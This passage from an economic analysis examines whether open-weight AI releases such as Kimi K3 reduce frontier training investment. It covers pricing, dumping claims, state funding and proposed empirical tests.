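| July 2025 | Kimi K2 | Open | 3.0 |
| July 2025 | Grok 4 | Closed | 500 |

In 2024, Meta's largest training run came close in size to those behind the largest closed models. That November, Epoch AI estimated that the largest open models were about 15 months behind the largest closed ones in training compute. Chinese developers then took the lead in open-weight models with much smaller training runs. Grok 4, a closed model, used about 13 times as much training compute as Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and more than 160 times as much as the Chinese model K2.

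Moonshot made K3 larger to narrow the gap with the best closed models. The model's technical report argues that open-weight developers had progressed quickly with reinforcement learning and longer inference but had barely scaled up pretraining, so the best closed models would pull further ahead.

K2 had 32 billion active parameters and was trained on 15.5 trillion tokens. If Moonshot trained K3 on twice as many tokens as K2, pretraining took about 19 trillion trillion operations, slightly fewer than were used to train GPT-4 in 2023. Matching the training compute of Llama 3.1 405B would have required about 61 trillion tokens. Reinforcement learning adds to the total, and Moonshot created 51.2 million isolated virtual machines to train and test K3. But even ten times the pretraining estimate would be less than half the figure for Grok 4.

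The largest training run behind an open-weight model may still be Meta's 2024 run. If the 15-month lag had held, an open model would have matched Grok 4's training compute by October 2026. Open models have fallen further behind in training compute but remain only a few months behind in capability.

Publishers of open weights can afford their own training partly because they share methods, which saves each of them some experiments. Moonshot's K3 uses DeepSeek's technique for compressing the information a model keeps about earlier text, and it improves on DeepSeek's way of dividing work among parts of the network. Moonshot in turn published software that other developers can use to train models like K3.

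Small training runs fit Ball's argument, but US export controls would restrict Chinese developers even if they kept every model closed. Meta is a better test because those controls don't limit its purchases of advanced chips. Muse Spark Open has 42 billion active parameters, about a tenth as many as Llama 3.1 405B, according to Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026). Unless Meta trained it on an enormous amount of data, the company used less computation for its best open model in 2026 than in 2024, although its total AI spending had grown several times over. Better designs explain some of the reduction, since most large models now use only a fraction of their parameters for each token.

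### Other publishers and what they sell

Nvidia's $26 billion commitment to open-weight research equals about one month of its data-center revenue, so a small increase in chip sales over several years would repay it. Lambert notes that Nvidia also publishes much of the training data for its Nemotron models, which makes them more useful to other developers than if it released only the weights.

Amazon closed its main AI lab in July 2026, then on December 1 unexpectedly published the weights of Ergo, a model with about a trillion parameters. Lambert said on his podcast that Amazon, which makes its own AI chips, was trying to turn models into a commodity. Amazon's chief executive had told investors that customers wanted a good open model they could control and worried about depending on China.

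Amazon is the closest example here of a publisher that trains less. But its earlier Nova models were weak competitors, so it had good reason to scale back frontier training even without pressure from open weights. Ergo has a revenue-sharing license, which suggests Amazon doesn't expect cloud and chip sales to provide the whole return.

Alibaba runs a large cloud business and owns a stake in Moonshot, so it can profit from other developers' open models as well as its own. It has published many Qwen models under permissive terms. However, Alderson says Alibaba increasingly offers new models through its paid interface first and never publishes some of them. Alibaba would have little reason to delay or withhold models if renting out servers fully replaced the income from exclusive access.

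The French developer Mistral has no comparable business to support it. It sells access to its models, helps companies run them, and restricts commercial use of some of the weights it publishes. In 2025 the Dutch company ASML, which makes chipmaking machines, led a €1.7 billion investment in Mistral. This is another case of the hardware industry paying for open-weight training. Mistral announced its Large 4 model in October 2026, but as Lambert noted, Meta published the weights of a stronger model before Mistral had released its own.

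OpenAI released its open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025. Training the larger one took 2.1 million hours on Nvidia H100 chips, which would cost about $4 million at $2 an hour. OpenAI's income from ChatGPT could easily cover that cost, and the company kept GPT-5, released the same week, closed. The gpt-oss release is therefore poor evidence that a company can afford to publish frontier models.

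### The dumping charge

Some critics accuse Chinese developers of dumping, or selling below cost to drive out rivals. In this account, Moonshot gives away an expensive model, American developers can't recover their training costs, and Moonshot raises its prices once they have gone.

Trade law defines dumping differently, as exporting a product for less than its normal price at home. Kimi K3's weights are free to download in both China and the United States, so there is no price difference. Investigators can sometimes use production costs instead, but the rules cover goods and are hard to apply to a free download.

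US law on predatory pricing is closer to what the critics mean. Since a 1993 Supreme Court ruling, a company suing a rival for predatory pricing must show that the rival charged less than its costs and was likely to recover the losses later through higher prices. Whether open weights are priced below cost depends on which costs count. Another copy of K3 costs Moonshot almost nothing, so a price of zero is hardly below cost. If training costs count, Moonshot has priced K3 below cost, but Meta and OpenAI have done the same with their open weights.

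Recovering the losses would be difficult because Moonshot can't withdraw K3's published weights. If it kept its next model's weights private and tripled the price, customers could keep using K3 through Fireworks or on their own servers, though this would protect them less as K3 became outdated. Alderson worries that Chinese developers could similarly stop publishing weights, merge into a few large companies and raise prices, but he doesn't accuse them of planning it.

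Moonshot doesn't currently look much like a company trying to drive out rivals. It charges more for K3 than several American companies charge for closed models, and it seeks a share of other hosts' revenue through its license. DeepSeek fits that description better because it has no such licensing condition and has often set very low prices. But DeepSeek raised its prices in August 2026, while its American competitors were still growing.

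### State money and the companies' reasons

A government could keep an unprofitable publisher going indefinitely. Scientific American reported that Ball feared states would end up paying for AI altogether, a future he called "full AI communism".

Chinese developers receive some state money. State-owned China Mobile took part in Moonshot's $2 billion round in May, alongside the delivery company Meituan and the private equity firm CPE. In March 2025, state-backed investors from three Chinese cities put about 1.8 billion yuan, or $250 million, into Zhipu. Press reports later that year described electricity subsidies for data centers that used Chinese chips. President Xi Jinping has also given open models political support, calling for "open source, collaboration and sharing" at a conference in Shanghai in July 2026.

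Alderson suggests the subsidies may be heavy but gives no figures. Most of Moonshot's known investors are private, including Alibaba, Tencent and the venture firms IDG Capital and HSG. They expect to make money, and the planned share sale would give them a way to. Electricity subsidies also help developers of closed models, so they aren't a payment for publishing weights.

Switzerland is a small example of what Ball feared, although its taxpayers paid for an additional model rather than replacing private investors who had given up. Two public universities and the national supercomputing center published Apertus, an open model with 70 billion parameters, in September 2025. Training it on 15 trillion tokens would have taken about 6 trillion trillion operations, a sixth as many as Llama 3.1 405B.

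The companies rarely describe publishing as a sacrifice. Meta says it wants everyone to have access to the best models, which is hard to reconcile with keeping Wonder closed. Zuckerberg also argued in August that US restrictions on AI benefit foreign developers (Nolan, 2026, *Meta launches new open-weight AI models, as Mark Zuckerberg knocks U.S. ‘restrictions’*). Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution pointed out that Moonshot can still sell subscriptions and access to K3 after others begin hosting it, and that wider use increases its influence.

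DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, answered Ball's argument more directly in a 2024 interview with the Chinese publication 36Kr. He said that keeping a model closed protects a company only temporarily, and that publishing helps it attract talented people. If competitors will catch up within months anyway, a developer gives up little by publishing.

This reasoning works better for a company that is behind its competitors, because its customers can already buy a better model elsewhere. Anthropic earns most of its revenue from its newest models, so publishing their weights at launch would cost it far more than publishing K3's weights cost Moonshot.

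## How data could tell the predictions apart

Much of the evidence so far fits both predictions. A better test needs a measure on which the predictions differ and an estimate of what would have happened if nobody had published model weights.

### What each prediction implies

The table compares Ball's prediction with the stronger form of the hardware prediction, Rohit Krishnan's argument that a larger AI market also keeps paying for frontier training. The weaker form concerns only the chips that run models, so it implies nothing about the largest training run or how investors treat the labs.

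| Measure | Open weights slow frontier training | Money moves into hardware and still pays for training | Do they agree? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest training run, against its earlier trend | Falls below the trend | Stays on the trend or rises above it | No |
| Training's share of developers' computing | Falls, because less margin is left for training | Falls, because use grows faster than training | Yes |
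| Closed developers' prices | Fall where open models are close, hold up elsewhere | Fall where open models are close, hold up elsewhere | Yes |
| Server purchases by businesses | Could go either way | Rise | No, but a rise fits both |
| Terms on which labs raise money | Get worse | Hold steady or improve | No |

Training's share of a developer's computing can fall even as the amount used for training grows. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that research and training took about half of OpenAI's computing in 2025, down from a larger share in 2024. Over the same period, OpenAI's capacity grew from the equivalent of 386,000 Nvidia H100 chips to 1.7 million. Even if research and training had used every chip in 2024, half of the later total would be more than twice as much. The share could also rise while research shrank, contrary to what Ball's prediction would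 suggest, if customers left a closed developer faster than it cut its research.

Prices are no better at separating the predictions, because both begin with a fall in prices. *The Price of Progress* (2025) groups models by their score on a test of graduate-level science questions and tracks the prices of the cheapest models in each group. For scores between 40 and 60 percent, closed models suddenly became cheaper while open ones did not, which hints at competition rather than better technology. Ball and Krishnan would both expect competition to lower prices in this way.

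The terms on which labs raise money are more useful, and some of them are public. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes $34.5 billion of debt raised to buy Google's AI chips, which Anthropic will lease. Broadcom, which supplies the chips, promised to cover part of the losses on $30 billion of this debt if Anthropic stops paying. Investors accepted 5.75 percent interest on most of the protected debt but wanted 8.5 percent on the unprotected $4.5 billion. Holders of the unprotected debt are also last in line for repayment, so Broadcom's promise explains only part of the 2.75 percentage point gap.

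Broadcom and the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone plan more deals of this kind through 2028. If interest rates on unprotected debt rose relative to those on other risky corporate debt after strong open-weight releases, that would support Ball's prediction. The increase might still have little effect on training. An extra 2.75 percentage points on $24 billion costs $660 million a year, while Anthropic spends close to $40 billion a year on computing at its third-quarter rate, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*.

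### Investment without open weights

The effect of open weights on investment is

actual investment − investment if nobody had published weights.

Company accounts contain only the first number. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, and Epoch AI finds that this spending grows about fourfold a year. If the bill would have been $11.8 billion without open weights, they would have cut it by 15 percent, and it would still be far higher than a year earlier. If spending would otherwise have grown fourfold over the year, open weights would have to cut it by three-quarters to keep the bill from rising.

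Rising investment after an open release therefore doesn't refute the decelerationist claim. Rising chip sales don't confirm the hardware prediction either, because companies would have bought more chips anyway.

OpenRouter's traffic data don't establish how much usage closed models have lost to open ones. Taboga estimates that the closed models of Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI handled 4.6 trillion tokens a week there in January 2026 and 13.2 trillion in July, while their share fell from 62 to 23 percent. With 62 percent of July's traffic, they would have handled 36 trillion tokens a week. But much of July's traffic might not have existed without cheap open models. The four companies could have lost anywhere from zero to almost 23 trillion tokens a week, depending on how much of the open models' traffic would otherwise have gone to them.

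A researcher has to estimate the missing number from something observable, such as an earlier trend or a group of products that open models barely affected. Either estimate can be wrong if something else changes at the same time.

### Other causes of the same changes

The largest complication is that overall demand for AI is growing. Josh You and Lynette Bye (2026), in *An update on AI's most important number*, report that OpenAI's annualized revenue rose from $13 billion to over $40 billion in the year to August 2026. Growth that fast can hide the loss of some customers to open models. It can also make an open release appear to increase hardware spending, if a company that hosts the new model buys chips it would have needed anyway.

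The supply of computing power has not kept up with demand. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates that token demand is growing roughly tenfold a year and the capacity to serve a given model 3.4-fold, though it calls the demand figures highly uncertain. Developers that are short of chips have to choose how to use them. OpenAI began closing its video service Sora while the number of developers using Codex climbed to four million a week, according to Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch*. A developer might also move chips from training to serving paying customers, which would lower its training share for reasons unrelated to Kimi K3. Power shortages have a similar effect because chips can't train models without electricity.

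A data center that uses a gigawatt of power takes about two years to build, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*. If K3 discouraged someone from starting one in July 2026, the effect on computing capacity would not appear until around the middle of 2028. New contracts and canceled options would show the decision much sooner.

Growth in training compute may also slow for reasons unrelated to open-weight models. Epoch AI finds that frontier training runs have been getting about 1.4 times longer each year, and expects them to reach nine months by around 2027. Runs longer than that probably don't make economic sense. If training compute had been growing fivefold a year and runs stopped getting longer, growth would drop to about 3.6-fold a year unless developers added chips faster. A researcher who saw this slowdown in 2028 could easily attribute it to open-weight models by mistake.

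Open releases also aren't random, because developers consider competition when choosing how open to be, as in the economic model of Xu and colleagues, and scarce computing can influence that choice. Suppose a worldwide memory shortage leaves several developers unable to serve more customers, so they publish their weights and let others do it. The same shortage makes OpenAI postpone a training run. Training would slow down just after a wave of open releases, but the shortage would have caused both.

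Comparing open releases with closed ones only partly solves this. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025), which studies how bond yields move around model releases, notes that open models tend to be further from the frontier and more often come from Chinese labs. Neither difference consistently explained the paper's results, but a study of investment would have to check both again.

### Faster progress with less spending

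Training budgets are secret, and fast progress in public capability scores doesn't show that nobody has cut them, because new methods can also raise scores. The frontier on the Epoch Capabilities Index has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. Epoch AI describes the growth of training compute with a single rate for the whole period since 2020, so much of the faster progress probably came from a new method rather than a sudden increase in the size of training runs.

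Developers also use AI in their own research, to write code and run experiments. Mowshowitz summarizes Anthropic's core business plan as "closing the loop", meaning that its AI would help build better AI. If this work yields a training method that gets 18 percent more out of each chip, it makes up for a 15 percent cut in training compute. Capability would advance on schedule, and the scores would not show the cut, even though the same method with the full budget would have advanced the frontier further.

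AI research also makes training and inference harder to separate. An agent that designs experiments is a finished model answering requests, so a developer might record the chips it runs on as inference. Training's recorded share would then fall even though the developer is spending more on research.

### A comparison across tasks

Open models are much closer substitutes for closed ones in some kinds of work than in others, so a study could compare the two kinds of work. Mozilla finds that open and closed models perform equally well in frontend coding, the building of the parts of websites and apps that users see. K3 debuted at the top of a ranking based on developers' blind votes. Closed models still have a clear lead in professional knowledge work.

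A difference-in-differences study compares how much each group changed. Suppose spending on closed models grew by 20 percent for frontend coding in the six months after K3 and by 50 percent for knowledge work. The estimated effect of K3 on spending for frontend coding would be −30 percentage points. The comparison removes general growth in demand if that growth would have raised spending in both groups by the same percentage.

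Zhang and colleagues have already assembled much of the data for such a study. Their weekly OpenRouter figures show how many tokens each model handled in each of twelve kinds of use. But the categories are too broad. About half of the classified tokens fall under programming, which includes frontend work as well as difficult engineering problems where Fable 5 beats K3. OpenRouter could sort the requests more finely, and the payments company Stripe, which agreed to buy OpenRouter in August, may soon control that data. The largest customers are missing from OpenRouter's data. Anthropic and OpenAI have the records of their direct sales, and Amazon, Google and Microsoft have the records of sales through their marketplaces.

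Prices would be a poor outcome to study this way because a developer normally charges the same list price per token for building a website as for drafting a legal memo. List prices also rarely change. Closed developers changed the list price of an existing version in only 4.8 percent of the months that Zhang and colleagues observed. A useful price measure would need the discounts in private contracts, matched to the work each customer does, and those data are harder to obtain than spending by task.

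The comparison also works only if the two groups were on similar paths before K3, and they may not have been. A leading model loses half its share of programming tokens in about nine weeks, but takes seven months in role-play and shows no decline in translation. A researcher would have to choose tasks with similar histories or correct for their different rates of decline.

A good way to check an estimate of an event's effect is to repeat the calculation for dates when nothing special happened. Zhang and colleagues tried to use DeepSeek's cheap January 2025 models to measure how customers respond to price. When they applied the same method to every eight-week period in their data, the estimate for the DeepSeek period fell in the middle of the results. They had measured the ordinary relationship between price and use, with no sign of a DeepSeek shock.

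The study could test part of the hardware prediction if it also had data on chip-hours. Inference providers such as Fireworks and Together have this data for their customers, and closed developers have it for their own models. If total computing grew faster in frontend coding than in knowledge work after K3, cheap open models probably increased the use of hardware. If the closed models' share shrank without that faster growth, customers mostly moved existing work.

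This design can't measure training budgets, because one training run produces a model for all tasks. It also exaggerates the loss if a company uses its savings from coding to buy more closed-model use for legal work, because the comparison group then grows.

### Lab budgets around surprising releases

A second study would look at the budgets directly. If a lab already knew in March that K3 was coming, it may have changed its plans then, and its budget would not change when the model was released in July. The study therefore needs releases that surprised people. To identify them, a researcher could compare each open model's benchmark scores with forecasts made before its release, or use the share-price reactions that event studies measure.

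For each surprise, the researcher would compare a lab's plans for the same future year from before and after it. For K3, these might be the 2027 training budgets from June and September 2026. Comparing plans avoids waiting for data centers to open. It would strongly support Ball's argument if OpenAI and Anthropic cut their plans after several surprises while Google and Meta, which have advertising income, did not.

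Several surprises are needed because releases are so frequent. In Zhang and colleagues' data, a model's share of revenue fell by about 23 percent in the four weeks after a comparable rival appeared, and by about 21 percent in the rare periods without such a release. With only four or five large labs, one unusual event, such as Anthropic's stock-market listing, could also distort the result.

The labs' finance departments hold the best data. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of their hardware, so the cloud companies that rent it to them know how much they have reserved. Lenders such as Apollo see part of the plans too. Researchers outside these companies have much less to work with:

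- Anthropic has to publish regular accounts now that its shares are listed, but its total computing bill doesn't show what it planned to spend on a training run.
- Epoch AI has enough data to break down the spending of only three developers, Anthropic, MiniMax and Zhipu.
- Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic used the equivalent of 842,000 to 1.7 million H100 chips at the end of 2025, a range far too wide to reveal a 15 percent cut.

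A cutback by one developer would be hard to detect in worldwide chip sales. Epoch AI estimates OpenAI's share of the world's working AI computing at 10 to 15 percent at the end of 2025. If OpenAI had used 15 percent less, total use would have fallen by about 2 percent.

The study also needs data on labs' entire research budgets, because final training runs used less than half of OpenAI's research computing in 2024. A lab under pressure could protect its next large run by cutting experiments. Its largest runs would stay on trend for a while, but later models would suffer.

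### How small a cut would be visible

Training compute grows so quickly that a substantial cut causes only a short delay. If it grows by a factor of g each year and open weights reduce it by a fraction c, developers reach any given scale later by

delay in years = −ln(1 − c) ÷ ln(g).

With fourfold growth, a 15 percent cut means a delay of about six weeks. Epoch AI currently estimates fivefold growth, which shortens the delay to a little over five weeks. The table also uses the ends of Epoch AI's 90 percent interval for this rate.

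| Growth in training compute per year | Delay from a 15% cut | Delay from a 30% cut | Delay from a 50% cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4× | 6.1 weeks | 13.4 weeks | 26.1 weeks |
| 5× | 5.3 weeks | 11.6 weeks | 22.5 weeks |
| 6× | 4.7 weeks | 10.4 weeks | 20.2 weeks |

A single 15 percent cut would delay training runs of a given size by about five weeks. Nobody could detect that from release dates, because extra safety tests or a late shipment of chips can easily postpone a launch by as much. A 50 percent cut would cause a delay of about five months, which should be visible if outsiders knew how large the training runs were.

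Developers often don't publish enough for anyone to estimate the size of their training runs. In July 2026, the largest run known to Epoch AI was still the one for Grok 4, which had been released a year earlier. If the largest runs had kept growing fivefold a year, somebody would have completed one five times as large by then. Developers may have fallen behind that trend, or they may have completed such a run without publishing enough to show it.

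A cut that repeats every year has a larger effect because it compounds. If open weights lowered annual growth in training compute by 15 percent, from 5 times to 4.25 times, compute would be 39 percent smaller after three years than without the cut. Developers would reach 125 times today's scale about four months later. But 4.25 is within Epoch AI's interval of 4 to 6 times a year, so even this slowdown could go unnoticed in the trend for years.
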